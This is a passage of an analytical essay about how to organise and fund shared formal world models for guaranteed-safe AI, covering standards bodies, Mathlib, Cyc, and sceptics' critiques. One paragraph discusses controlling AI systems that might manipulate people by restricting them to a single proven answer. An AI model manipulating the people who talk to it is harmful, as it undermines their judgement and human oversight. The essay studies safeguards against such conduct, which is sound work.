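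Dassault does not seem to have used this position to shut out its rivals, since many of them support both standards. Without its investment, Modelica might have remained a niche language. The imbalance between sellers and buyers of engineering software looks more worrying. Most of the ten organisations that vote on FMI are sellers, while Boeing and Renault contribute without a vote and Volkswagen only advises. Any of these three could apply for a voting seat, though some may prefer to spend their time elsewhere.

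If a company has promised to build a product, OMG lets it veto changes to the standard during finalisation. OMG argues that no company would make such a promise if other members could then add features it could not afford to build, and says that companies rarely use the veto. The rule seems reasonable for a modelling tool, but in a standard for safety proofs it could let a vendor block a correction because its own product would fail. Regulators, grid operators and independent safety researchers would need votes on the final text, and somebody would probably have to pay for their time.

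The last objection is that some standards bodies sell their texts, and a proof certificate is much less useful if outsiders have to buy the definitions before they can check it. The three cases mostly avoid this problem. The Modelica Association publishes FMI under an open licence, and OMG puts its finished specifications on its website. Grieve gave his draft to HL7 on condition that it be freely available, as motorcycleguy (2012), a health IT blogger, reported at the time.

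OMG restricts drafts and discussions to members during evaluation and voting, and Siegel advertises this as a commercial advantage. If a safety standard were developed this way, outsiders would learn about a mistake in it only after the vote. The SysML team made its drafts public, which shows that this secrecy is unnecessary.

Giving a standard away can still leave a consortium short of money. HL7's revenue rose from $3.6 million in 2012 to $10.5 million in 2024 even though it gives FHIR away, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Health Level Seven International*. But it lost $2.5 million in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024. Contributions, which include grants, made up 28 per cent of its revenue in 2024, whereas its filings recorded none as late as 2018. A consortium for world models should not expect fees alone to cover its costs, particularly if few of its members are rich software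 companies.

### Which jobs a consortium could do

A consortium seems best suited to maintaining the common language once people depend on it. It can own the text and the trademark, collect error reports and notify users of changes. In *Proposed Breaking changes for FHIR R4*, for example, HL7 listed the changes that would break existing systems and asked implementers, before the fourth release of FHIR, how the changes would affect them. Utilities would want at least as much warning before they had to redo their proofs. Consortia are fairly durable, although their structure can change. In September 2025 OMG was rewriting its rules for a new legal entity, with a steering committee in place of its board of directors.

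A standards consortium could also maintain some domain models. The Modelica Association maintains a free library that had about 1,300 components in 2015, from electrical resistors to pumps. Toolmakers use the library as a benchmark for their software, and in that year the free tool OpenModelica could simulate 98 per cent of its examples. But the components are generic, so an engineer still has to supply the measurements needed to model a particular pump. A consortium is less obviously suited to maintaining a detailed model of the Spanish grid, because one operator knows the grid best and may not want to share the details with the consortium's members.

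Standards consortia usually leave tool-building to others. The Modelica Association leaves it to companies and to the Open Source Modelica Consortium, which aims to develop the software and not the language, according to OpenModelica's *Open Source Modelica Consortium*. An advantage of this separation is that the body defining correct behaviour does not also sell a product. A consortium could also write validation procedures, including criteria for when a model is credible enough for a given use, but it could not enforce them alone.

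Consortia look least suited to designing the original language. SysML v2, which gained new formal foundations inside OMG, looks like a weak counterexample, because engineers had used the first version for well over a decade, NIST had already developed some of the theory, and a small group did most of the writing. OMG was redesigning a language that already had users and vendors, which Ammann's meta-ontology does not yet have.

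That also suggests that members can meet early to compare requirements but should probably not start voting on a specification until a prototype has done one real task and several organisations want to exchange models with it. Grieve's draft could handle laboratory reports before HL7 adopted it, and FMI had prototypes in about ten tools before it became a permanent project of the Modelica Association. Eliot Muir, the head of a health software company, described the alternative in a 2011 blog post quoted in InformationWeek's *Free The Health Data*: "Complicated standards can be pushed for a while but ultimately markets reject them."

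MODELISAR's handover is also a useful model for ARIA. When the project's funding ended in December 2011, the main partners moved FMI to the Modelica Association, which changed its statutes to accept standards other than its own language. This meant they did not have to found a new organisation. Ammann's team could look for a similar host before the end of 2027, if a few companies have used the tools by then and want to keep them. The host would still need money for large improvements. More than a decade after the handover, Modelica Association's *External Projects* lists a €10.4 million research project, partly paid for by three governments, among those that support the development of Modelica and FMI.

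## Open-source foundations and community-run libraries

The Modelica Association could take over FMI because a few dozen organisations had written it and several wanted to keep using it. A library of world models would need many more authors, most of whom would contribute something small, such as a correction to the model of one type of transformer. Open-source software projects often grow this way, and non-profit foundations support some of them. The best precedent in formal mathematics is Mathlib, the library for the Lean language, although it grew for eight years before it had its own organisation.

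### What a foundation does

Knowledge of a power grid is scattered among thousands of people, too many for a central team to hire. In an open library, each of them can fix the part they know. But a utility will hesitate to contribute its corrections if a rival might come to own them, or if a university might switch off the servers when a grant ends. A foundation reduces both risks. It typically owns the project's name, pays for its servers, collects membership fees and donations, and signs contracts, while the developers still decide what goes into the code.

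The non-profit AI Objectives Institute proposed an open-source project of this kind for Dalrymple's earlier architecture. It would divide the work into independent problems that academics, practitioners and enthusiasts could tackle in parallel. The first applications would be small decisions, such as allocating a public budget, and the simplest "world model" would be a council of experts who write down what they expect each policy to do. This would bring in users and feedback early, but a verifier could not use the experts' written opinions. The institute would also keep frontier AI capabilities out of the open project.

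Some foundations pay maintainers, the people who review and approve changes. The foundation for the programming language Rust employs some of them full-time or part-time, according to the Rust Project's *Maintainers in Residence*. One leads the team behind Rust's installer and also trains new contributors. Amazon and OpenAI praise the scheme in the Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence*, and OpenAI says it helps to fund the maintainers. Both companies use Rust, just as Lean's corporate donors use Lean.

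### How Mathlib grew

Mathlib began in the summer of 2017, when developers moved much of Lean's core library into a separate project. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University led it at first. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines of code in two years. In *2 million* (2025), van Doorn announced to other users that it had passed two million lines on 28 October 2025. By summer 2026 it had reached 2.3 million, according to *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on Xena Project, the blog of the mathematician and Mathlib maintainer Kevin Buzzard.

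| | 2019 | Second half of 2025 | Summer to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 140,000 | 1.9 million | 2.3 million |
| Contributors | 73 | More than 500 | 770 |
| Maintainers | 11 | About 30 | 28 |
| Open contributions | – | About 1,500 | About 3,000 |

The 2025 figures come from *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) and, for contributors, from the Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*. The 2026 counts of people come from *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), which also reports 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, though software generated many of these.

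Since 2019 the library has grown about sixteenfold, but the number of maintainers has grown only two-and-a-half-fold. In the last year the number of open contributions roughly doubled, while the number of maintainers did not rise. Many of these contributions are waiting for their contributors to revise them, so the open total overstates the review backlog. About 600 were active in the review queue in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

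### Review and decisions

A library with a proof checker still needs human reviewers, because the checker cannot verify that a definition captures what mathematicians mean by the word, or that other people will be able to build on it. Baanen and colleagues add that review is also how new contributors learn. They can try things without fear of breaking somebody else's proof, because an experienced user will look over the result.

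Anyone may review a contribution to Mathlib. A group of 32 experienced reviewers can recommend it, and one of the 28 maintainers must give final approval. About a third of accepted contributions have had a reviewer's recommendation first, which saves the maintainers a good deal of work. Programs do the more tedious checking, flagging bad formatting, unused assumptions and proofs likely to break when the library changes. Experimentally, they also suggest a reviewer who knows the subject and has time.

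According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*, existing maintainers invite new ones, who serve two-year terms. The project expects to renew each term unless the maintainer becomes inactive. Rothgang says the maintainers look for consensus, avoid majority votes where they can, and hold almost all technical discussions in public. This works for people who have similar training and mostly agree on what good mathematics looks like. Rival utilities and regulators would probably want a more formal way to settle disputes about a model, and a say in choosing maintainers.

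Much of the work is upkeep. When someone renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning that gives the new one. The move to Lean 4 was a much larger change because it could not run code written for Lean 3. Over ten months the community translated about a million lines, roughly a dozen files a day. To move quickly, they used workarounds and marked them with more than 5,000 notes in the code. By mid-2025 about 1,500 remained. Three people had dealt with over two thirds of the notes in the first quarter of that year, and at least two of them have worked for the Lean FRO.

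A volunteer community managed a migration that might have ended the library, although salaried people seem to have done much of the cleanup. Migrating a library of world models would be harder, because a translated model has to keep matching measurements as well as pass the checker.

### Money without control

Gerko's gift to the Mathlib Initiative would support about five people for three years if the initiative spends at the rate the Lean FRO planned for its own half. Massot (2025) opened a public thread, *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, in which Oliver Nash explained that the initiative is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy. It can stay there indefinitely or become an independent non-profit. Massot said the project needed a host to handle payroll, hiring and legal questions because nobody in it could do this work or wanted to learn how.

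The initiative's staff help to review contributions, but the maintainers still decide what to accept. One user, Chris Hughes, worried that few outsiders would grasp the distinction, because the initiative would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name. The two groups also overlap, since Adam Topaz is both a maintainer and a senior manager at the initiative. That need not be a problem, because a foundation probably works better if some of its staff understand the project, and there is no sign that Gerko or Renaissance Philanthropy has tried to dictate what goes into Mathlib.

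Mathlib grew to 1.9 million lines with maintainers, rules and free tools but no dedicated budget, which suggests that a shared library doesn't need a foundation to grow. A foundation seems more useful for paying people to maintain a library once it has become large.

### AI-written contributions

AI has made the shortage of reviewers worse. In 2026, an OpenAI model called Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as many as Mathlib's volunteers had written in nine years. Then a team of Claude agents produced the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on the proof that the code "is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept".

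Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires them to say which tools they used and how, and to understand everything they submit. It warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of the library's standards for generality and maintainability, and that a contribution from someone who doesn't want to learn Lean would take more of the maintainers' effort than it was worth. Contributors may not use AI to write comments in discussions, and the maintainers do not accept reviews by AI. Rothgang worries that well-meant AI contributions will burn out the reviewers, and says the community is discussing further changes to the policy.

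This policy protects the maintainers' time but excludes most of the new formal mathematics from the library. Some of it can go into Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating. Tau Ceti always follows Mathlib's design decisions and never submits its own material to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt that material. For now, contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the project says it has barely any budget for the AI reviews, which it hopes its largest contributors will eventually fund.

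Mathlib's careful definitions make AI-written work that uses them far easier to trust. In July 2026 Buzzard received a 1,076-line AI-written file, presented as answering a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. He satisfied himself in less than five minutes that it did. The theorem's statement used only concepts from Mathlib, so he could check that it was the right statement and leave the proof to the proof checker.

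World formalisation could copy this division, with a small library of concepts that experts have audited and a much larger body of models that AI systems write using those concepts. An auditor who already trusts the definition of a voltage limit does not have to reread it in every model. But the five-minute check would not work for these models. Buzzard could ignore a thousand lines of proof because a mistake in them would have stopped the file from compiling, whereas a model with the wrong resistance for a cable would still compile.

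### Two projects with more at stake

Biologists have been building a shared library of empirical claims, the Gene Ontology, since 1998. Researchers who ran databases on fruit flies, mice and yeast started it because each database described the same gene functions in different words. Its terms cover what a gene's product does, which larger process it contributes to, and where in the cell it acts. Professional curators, many of whom work for the databases, read experimental papers and attach these terms to genes. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has paid for much of the central work.

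Each of these statements cites a source and carries an evidence code. One code means somebody measured the activity directly, another that a curator inferred it from a similar gene, and another that software assigned it without anyone checking the individual case. Users can therefore exclude kinds of evidence too weak for their purpose. The codes describe only the type of evidence, though, and a direct measurement can still come from a bad experiment.

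A library of world models should copy this feature of the Gene Ontology first. Each number in a grid model could carry a code showing whether it came from the manufacturer's data sheet, a test on the actual machine, a recorded disturbance or an engineer's guess. An auditor could then check how much of a safety proof rests on guesses. The Gene Ontology is otherwise much simpler than a world model. It can record that a gene takes part in a process, but it does not predict how fast the process will run if the temperature changes.

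The OBO Foundry extends the approach to other parts of biology and medicine. It is a loose alliance of projects, and its coordination is largely voluntary. Member projects agree to use open licences and a common format, to define their scope so that they don't duplicate one another, and to name a person responsible for each vocabulary. Each keeps its own developers and raises its own money. Agreeing on principles takes little money, but an alliance like this cannot do much when a member loses its only curator.

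The seL4 Foundation oversees the seL4 kernel, on which people's safety can directly depend. It collects membership fees and coordinates the project, while a technical committee makes decisions about the kernel. Anyone who changes the verified code must also get the proofs repaired, and few volunteers can repair them. When CSIRO dropped the kernel's developers, the foundation could not simply hire them, and a university had to take them in.

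A project that needs rare skills therefore needs both a neutral home and an employer for the people who have them, and membership fees may not cover their salaries. A grid model would be one such project, because it would need power engineers who can also write formal specifications.

### The Gaia Network

All these projects have some central authority over what they publish. The proposed Gaia Network would have none. It would connect many probabilistic models, each describing a particular thing, such as one farm, or a class of things, such as all farms. Whoever knows a subject best would host its model and supply the data. Each model's results would feed into related models, so a model of a farm in Colombia could use measurements from similar land elsewhere.

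Its designers compare it to the web rather than to Wikipedia. Several models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them. The designers think this would scale better than Dalrymple's plan, which they consider too centralised. They doubt that a scientific collaboration like CERN could grow a thousandfold without breaking down, whereas companies already have reasons to improve models of their own business.

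Their argument about incentives has three steps:

1. Models would update on new data by Bayesian inference, so honest errors would tend to disappear as evidence accumulated.
2. The network would never delete anything and would keep a record of which sources had been reliable. Bad models would therefore add noise but not destroy good ones, and users could learn to give them less weight.
3. As the network became more accurate, filtering out bad models would become cheaper and access to the good ones more valuable. More people would then join and contribute.

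The network would pay contributors according to how much each piece of information improved a model. It would measure improvement by the drop in free energy, a quantity from statistics that rises when a model predicts the data badly or is more complicated than necessary.

The company Digital Gaia built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023, with the conservation organisation Savimbo and others. Each node represented a piece of land and combined reports from farming projects with satellite data to estimate the land's current and future condition, so that donors and buyers of carbon credits could judge the projects. The team used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge into a model. They say the pilot's users wanted a finished product, but the team ran out of money to build one.

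The incentive argument relies on the free-energy payments and the models of whom to trust, but the prototype included neither. It shows that nodes can share what they learn about land, but not that strangers would contribute good models or that bad models would lose influence. One of the proposal's advocates concedes that joining would bring little or no benefit while the network was small. He would rather see companies build separate applications first and agree on a common protocol once they had something to exchange.

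Rare events are a more serious difficulty for safety. A network that rewards accurate prediction gives the largest rewards for predicting outcomes that occur often. A model of tomorrow's electricity demand gets a score every day, but a model of how a grid collapses might go ten years without one. The network could still help safety by supplying rival models that a central team might have missed, since a verifier should consider every model that nobody can rule out. For that purpose, a user should not just pick the best predictor, and many of the models would need a more formal description than the network's designers require.

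### Do volunteers write what safety needs?

People contribute to open projects partly for fun, and there is no reason to expect their interests to match a safety engineer's needs. Mathlib's contribution guide includes the maintainers' own mathematical interests among the considerations for a new topic, because they will have to look after the code, and suggests putting other topics in separate projects. Rothgang calls the library's scope controversial and lists physics and computer science among the difficult cases.

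That is a reasonable rule for a mathematical library, where unpopular theorems can be left for later. But a grid model with a gap may be useless for a proof. The blackout in Spain and Portugal involved voltage control practices and generators that disconnected too quickly, and somebody would have to describe these for hundreds of plants. Few people would do this as a hobby, and almost none of them would have the data.

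Money can direct some of the effort. The Gene Ontology's curators are employed to work through the literature. Buzzard's public grant for Fermat's Last Theorem commits him to contributing basic number theory to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy says Gerko's donation is partly meant to pay for definitions that programmers need. Its AI for Math Fund closed another call for proposals in March 2026. Tau Ceti directs effort more tightly, since its AI agents work through roadmaps that people control and avoid topics that somebody else has registered.

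AI also weakens the original objection, because an agent will describe the five-hundredth generator as readily as the first. But someone must still check the description, and Mathlib's experience suggests that reviewers are already harder to find than contributors. A bounty, which pays a fixed sum to whoever completes a specified piece of work, could worsen the shortage if it attracted hundreds of AI-written entries. It would work best where an automatic test can reject most entries, for example by checking whether a generator model reproduces recordings the entrants have not seen.

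A foundation for world models should therefore probably spend its first money on reviewers rather than authors. Many of the reviewers it needs already work for grid operators and equipment makers, so it may have to pay those employers for a day or two of their engineers' time each week. It would also need the employers' permission to look at the data.

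## Whether the obstacle is organisational: the sceptics and the record of Cyc

Paying engineers to review world models is worthwhile only if the models can become good enough to support a safety proof. Some researchers doubt that this is possible for the most serious threats, and if they are right, the choice between an FRO and a foundation hardly matters. Their opponents reply that engineers already have much of the necessary knowledge and have mainly lacked the tools and incentives to write it down formally. The debate is recent, but it has a precedent in Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common knowledge for a machine.

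### Dickson's argument and the replies

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson argued on the online forum LessWrong that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the major AI threats any time soon. Ammann later described his critique as one of the two most substantial she knew of. Dickson notes that no machine in physical use today comes with a proof that it will do no harm. Such a proof would be worth a great deal of money to a drone manufacturer, for example, so he thinks some would already exist if the idea were remotely practical.

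Dickson's first premise is that proofs concern symbols, not the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the software on the Perseverance Mars lander to fail. They did not prove that the lander would land, or that no transistor in its computer would break. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

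Many supporters of formal methods accept this premise, which amounts to the difference between verification and validation. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* favours formal methods for protecting infrastructure and makes the same distinction. Jobst Heitzig also raised it when Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, asked colleagues what he should explain better.

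Omohundro replies that engineers rely on such models every day. A standard handbook of mechanical design contains differential equations for bearings, gears and springs, along with tables of measured properties. Very few bridges built using such models collapse. If somebody wrote the design rules in a formal language, anyone could check whether a particular bridge followed them, without trusting its designer.

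One commenter objected that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. He thought he could easily design a bridge that followed the rules and collapsed. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can reveal cryptographic keys. A proof about the chip's digital logic would still be valid, but the attack exploits the physics underneath, so he proposes formally modelling that physics too.

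The handbook is good evidence that much of the knowledge already exists, and for ordinary engineering the remaining obstacle may well be organisational. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a controller that searches millions of possible actions for the best-scoring one may find gaps in its model even if nobody intends harm. Its model therefore has to be more robust than the one a careful human engineer needs.

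Dickson's second premise is that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He expects misinformation to be even harder to model, because the modeller wouldn't know whose mind to include.

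The two replies differ in how much biology they need. Omohundro would have a safety board approve a list of DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that a DNA synthesiser could not make anything else. He says he never proposed that a machine should work out which DNA is dangerous. Ammann would keep some of the biology but simplify it. A verifier would compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She admits that this is beyond current capabilities and would rule out some useful gene therapies.

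The approved list seems much more practical, but that is because it leaves the hardest question to a committee. The same may be true of many safety properties. If so, an institution that wanted quick results would look for properties that require modelling very little of the world, and would build a smaller library than its founders had imagined.

The third premise is that nobody can measure the starting conditions. Dickson thinks that models of the worst threats would have to include brains or bodies. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

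Omohundro replies that simulation is only one way to establish what a system will do. For example, a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k obeys m d²x/dt² = −kx. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. An engineer who knows k and an upper limit on E can therefore bound how far the weight will ever move, without knowing where it started. For the same reason, Ammann says that a model needs to be accurate but not exact.

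Such bounds are hard to keep narrow enough to use. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a program has to bound x − x. If it treats the two terms as unrelated, it gets a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the range of x into ten parts narrows the bound to between −0.1 and 0.1. But if a model has 20 uncertain quantities, splitting each into ten gives 10²⁰ cases to check. Better methods track how the quantities depend on one another, and Omohundro expects AI provers to use them well.

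Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, has called it "risible" to claim that such bounds can be both true and useful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders still have to convince everyone that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann's counterexample is a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis in simulation. The researchers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she acknowledges that nobody certified how wrong the springs might be, so the robot is evidence that an inexact model can be useful, but not that it can provide guarantees.

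She also argues that a proof need not cover a long period. An advanced controller could run as long as the verifier can show that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in states from which a simpler backup can recover it. This makes the problem much smaller, though somebody still has to model which states those are.

The main question is probably whether the bounds can be narrow enough, and the answer is likely to differ between fields. Evidence about a virus can't settle it for a power grid, or vice versa.

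### What better AI changes

Dickson added that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models. He observed that experts had already spent millions of hours on problems such as biological modelling, and doubted that AI systems at the level of human experts would make a decisive difference. The same argument applies to a new institution, which would also mostly add expert hours. Those experts worked separately and were not trying to build models that fit together, so their record seems to be weak evidence about whether a coordinated effort could produce a common language. But coordination alone would not supply missing scientific knowledge, such as what an unknown strand of RNA does.

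Two years later, the first half of his prediction looks correct, and proofs have become much easier to produce. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends the division of work that Buzzard used on the AI-written file, and notes that Amazon already verifies an authorisation language in Lean.

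The modelling half remains largely unsolved. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for machines with learned components are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and people's unstated expectations. An AI system can turn them into a formula that is grammatically correct but omits an important exception or assumes something the physical system does not support. The paper proposes that engineers combine AI drafts with consistency checks, tests and human review. An institution could organise that work, but the approach is still a research agenda.

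Dickson's last premise is that even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser cannot assure buyers that their machine matches the one the proof describes. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret modification. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection.

Part of the problem is organisational. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro and his critics disagreed about how much formal methods could have helped. One critic pointed out that a safe voyage also depends on managers who don't remove safety features, builders who follow the design and crews who maintain the ship, and that a proof about the design covers none of this. Omohundro would extend formal rules to manufacture and maintenance, with trustworthy records of every part, but somebody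 would still need the authority to make shipowners keep those records.

### Narrow claims and broad ones

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates defend the feasibility of guaranteed safety by talking about closed domains that scientists understand well, but argue for its importance by saying that the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He grants that different people often make the two claims.

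Sometimes the same person makes both modest and ambitious claims. *Provably Safe AI* begins with forecasts of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029, and a reader asked how its proposals would keep society safe from such systems. Omohundro answered with nearer-term projects, such as proving that voting and prediction markets follow their rules. The reader said that this was too modest to be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the modest projects were only a first stage, needed before anyone could build the more advanced solutions. The plan is coherent, but evidence that the first stage is feasible does not show that the later stages are.

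Ammann is more careful. She excludes any attempt to give an AI system good goals, and she excludes chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. She thinks power grids and supply chains are a good fit, and that many narrow applications could together protect much of society's infrastructure. But she also wants to use AI systems that might be able to manipulate anyone who talks to them, and another commenter asked how she would model human psychology for that purpose.

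Ammann's main answer is to avoid the need by having the AI system submit a solution together with proofs that it is correct and that no other solution is. The system could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which leaves it at most one bit of influence over people. But few practical problems have exactly one right answer. Ammann would allow some relaxation of the rule, and the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work would qualify. That question applies even to her best example, scheduling a grid's batteries, because a grid usually has many acceptable schedules.

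Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This objection seems weaker, since the monitor checks the model on which the guarantee depends, although "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for that arrangement.

A funder can avoid most of the scope problem by asking for work in one domain and judging its feasibility and value there. For an electricity grid, the value might be cheaper, more reliable power and better protection against attacks. Those benefits could be enough to justify an FRO, but not to justify describing its work as a solution to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

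### The bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds was invited to co-author Dalrymple's 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI but declined because he disagreed with many of its central claims. That summer, he offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, against the projects with a physical component in *Provably Safe AI*. He called the "provably unpickable" mechanical lock a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro does not bet, and said he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would. His co-author, apparently Goldhaber, accepted the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

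The terms were as follows.

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a design with a formal proof that it resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist.
- If the locks do exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed and loses if they make credible attempts and fail.
- The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick it must be able to study the design beforehand.
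- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone really made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

A member of the LessWrong team agreed to arbitrate. The person who took the bet later put his chances of winning below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, since AI might still speed up the work. At these odds he needed about a 9 per cent chance to break even, so by then the bet was roughly fair or slightly bad for him. Nobody in the discussion had reported such a lock by July 2026, and less than three months now remain before the first deadline.

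Hatfield-Dodds will probably win, but that would not be strong evidence that the lock is impossible. He predicted that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. He was willing to discuss a bet that counted only if somebody registered an attempt, but the final terms omitted that condition. If he wins because nobody tried, the result fits the view that the obstacle is organisational at least as well as it fits his own. But it still counts against the advocates, because a small project they considered useful and feasible seems to have attracted no team in two years.

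The history of chip design suggests that incentives matter. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* recalled that Intel gave millions of dollars to academic researchers in formal methods in the 1990s, after a notorious division fault in its Pentium processor. A company can't easily repair a chip it has already sold, so proofs are worth more to chipmakers than to most software companies. But digital circuits are also easier to model than most of the physical world, so the example doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

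### Cyc

Cyc has lasted much longer than any of these projects. Douglas Lenat had spent years on Eurisko, a program that discovered new rules of thumb and could change the rules it used to discover them. He became frustrated by the work of encoding knowledge of each new field. In July 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, an American industry research consortium, to build a general store of basic concepts and rules about how the world works. It would concentrate on implicit knowledge, which people rarely write down because everybody has it. A program could then reason from these facts, and Lenat hoped eventually to connect them to Eurisko.

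The project later moved to a company, Cycorp in Austin, Texas, with Lenat as chief executive. He died in 2023. The software's latest stable release came in November 2017, 33 years after the project began. Cyc therefore had an organisation that kept the work going for decades, which most of the DARPA programmes lacked. Yet this continuity did not make Cyc a common foundation for other people's AI systems, and the leading systems today acquire most of their general knowledge by training on text and other data.

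Counts of facts or years of labour wouldn't explain this, because they measure how much people wrote and not whether it helped anyone make better decisions. There are at least three possible explanations.

Cyc's method may have been wrong. Common sense has no obvious boundary, and most of its rules have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins don't, and neither does a bird in a small box. Cyc's developers also had to change the language they used, from frames, which describe each kind of thing by a list of its properties, to a richer language based on formal logic. Language models have since acquired a great deal of common knowledge without anyone writing it in logic. They still make mistakes and their answers come without proof, so they can replace Cyc better as a source of answers than as a basis for guarantees.

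Perhaps the institution was too closed. Cycorp controlled the knowledge base, and outsiders could not correct it as they can correct Mathlib. But Cyc was partly open. The language specification is public, Lenat co-wrote a textbook about the system, and a version called OpenCyc came with some free and open-source code.

A much more open alternative was the MIT Media Lab's Open Mind Common Sense, which let people contribute everyday facts over the web from 1999 to 2016. More than 15,000 people supplied over a million facts in English, or about 70 each on average. The project turned them into a network of related concepts that other researchers used. Openness clearly helped with recruitment. But the volunteers wrote ordinary sentences, which are far easier to write than formal logic and give a machine much less to reason from, so the project doesn't show that volunteers could have written Cyc.

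The remaining explanation is that Cyc faced too few demanding outside tests. A proof checker rejects a bad proof immediately, and a grid model has to match the recordings. Failure is much harder to define for a store of common sense. A company's customers can judge whether a particular application works, but outsiders learn little from this about the quality of the whole knowledge base. With clear public tests, other researchers might have discovered which parts were worth using, or Lenat might have changed his approach earlier.

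The method seems the most likely main cause of Cyc's limited influence. Cyc kept the goal of encoding common sense when it moved from a consortium to a company, and its influence remained limited under both. This is weak evidence, since neither organisation was open in the way Mathlib is. The lack of a clear test probably explains how the project could continue for so long without settling whether the method worked.

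Cyc is a better warning about formalising human behaviour than about formalising physical equipment. A model of an electrical transformer uses equations and measured quantities, and engineers can use instruments to show that it is wrong. A model of what a tired operator will do, or of how the public will react to a blackout, is much closer to the common sense that Cyc tried to encode. AI systems can now draft far more rules than Lenat's staff could write by hand, which removes one of Cyc's difficulties. But an institution using them could also accumulate an enormous library of untested rules in a year instead of a few decades.

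### What each side should accept as evidence

A fair test would use one bounded domain, such as the response of a regional grid to faults. The team would publish its model, its safety specification and the promised limits in advance. An operator would then rely on the certificate for a real decision, such as sending more power through a line than its current rules allow. If the grid stayed within the promised limits for several years, including during disturbances the team had not seen, sceptics should accept that useful guarantees about a physical system are possible. They could still reasonably deny that this shows anything about viruses or persuasion.

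The decision matters as much as the prediction, because a team could easily keep its promises by making them so loose that the operator learns nothing. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about useful bounds would then stand. The test should also include outsiders who study the model and look for conditions in which it fails, since those conditions might never arise in ordinary operation.

Advocates should accept a failure in the same spirit. If a capable team had enough money, good AI tools and full access to the plant, and its bounds still turned out to be useless or false, they should conclude that the science is not ready in that domain rather than propose a different kind of non-profit. A project that nobody starts, like the lock, should count as much weaker evidence that the science is not ready.

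An even more informative test would have two teams model the same grid, one with only public information and one with the owner's private data and permission to run tests. If only the second team produced useful guarantees, the main obstacle would be access, which an institution can negotiate or a regulator can require. If neither did, a better institution would probably not be enough.

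## Who decides what the shared models say

If engineers manage to write grid models that are good enough to rely on, many organisations will probably rely on the same ones. A correction that makes one utility's controller safer may then cost another utility a lot of money, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the correction. A library of world models would also contain judgements about risk, and information that could help an attacker. A single procedure is unlikely to suit all these decisions.

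### Four kinds of decision

- The core language. What does a statement in the library mean? A change here can affect every model, and everybody has to adopt the same answer. The people who should decide are those who understand the mathematics and those who would have to rewrite their models.
- The empirical content of a domain model. How quickly does wind cool a power line? Measurements should settle this, whatever the answer costs anyone.
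- The acceptable level of risk. How often may a controller black out a town? No measurement can answer this, and the town's residents have a claim to be heard even if they know nothing about transformers.
- Access. Who may see or run a model that shows which lines an attacker should cut?

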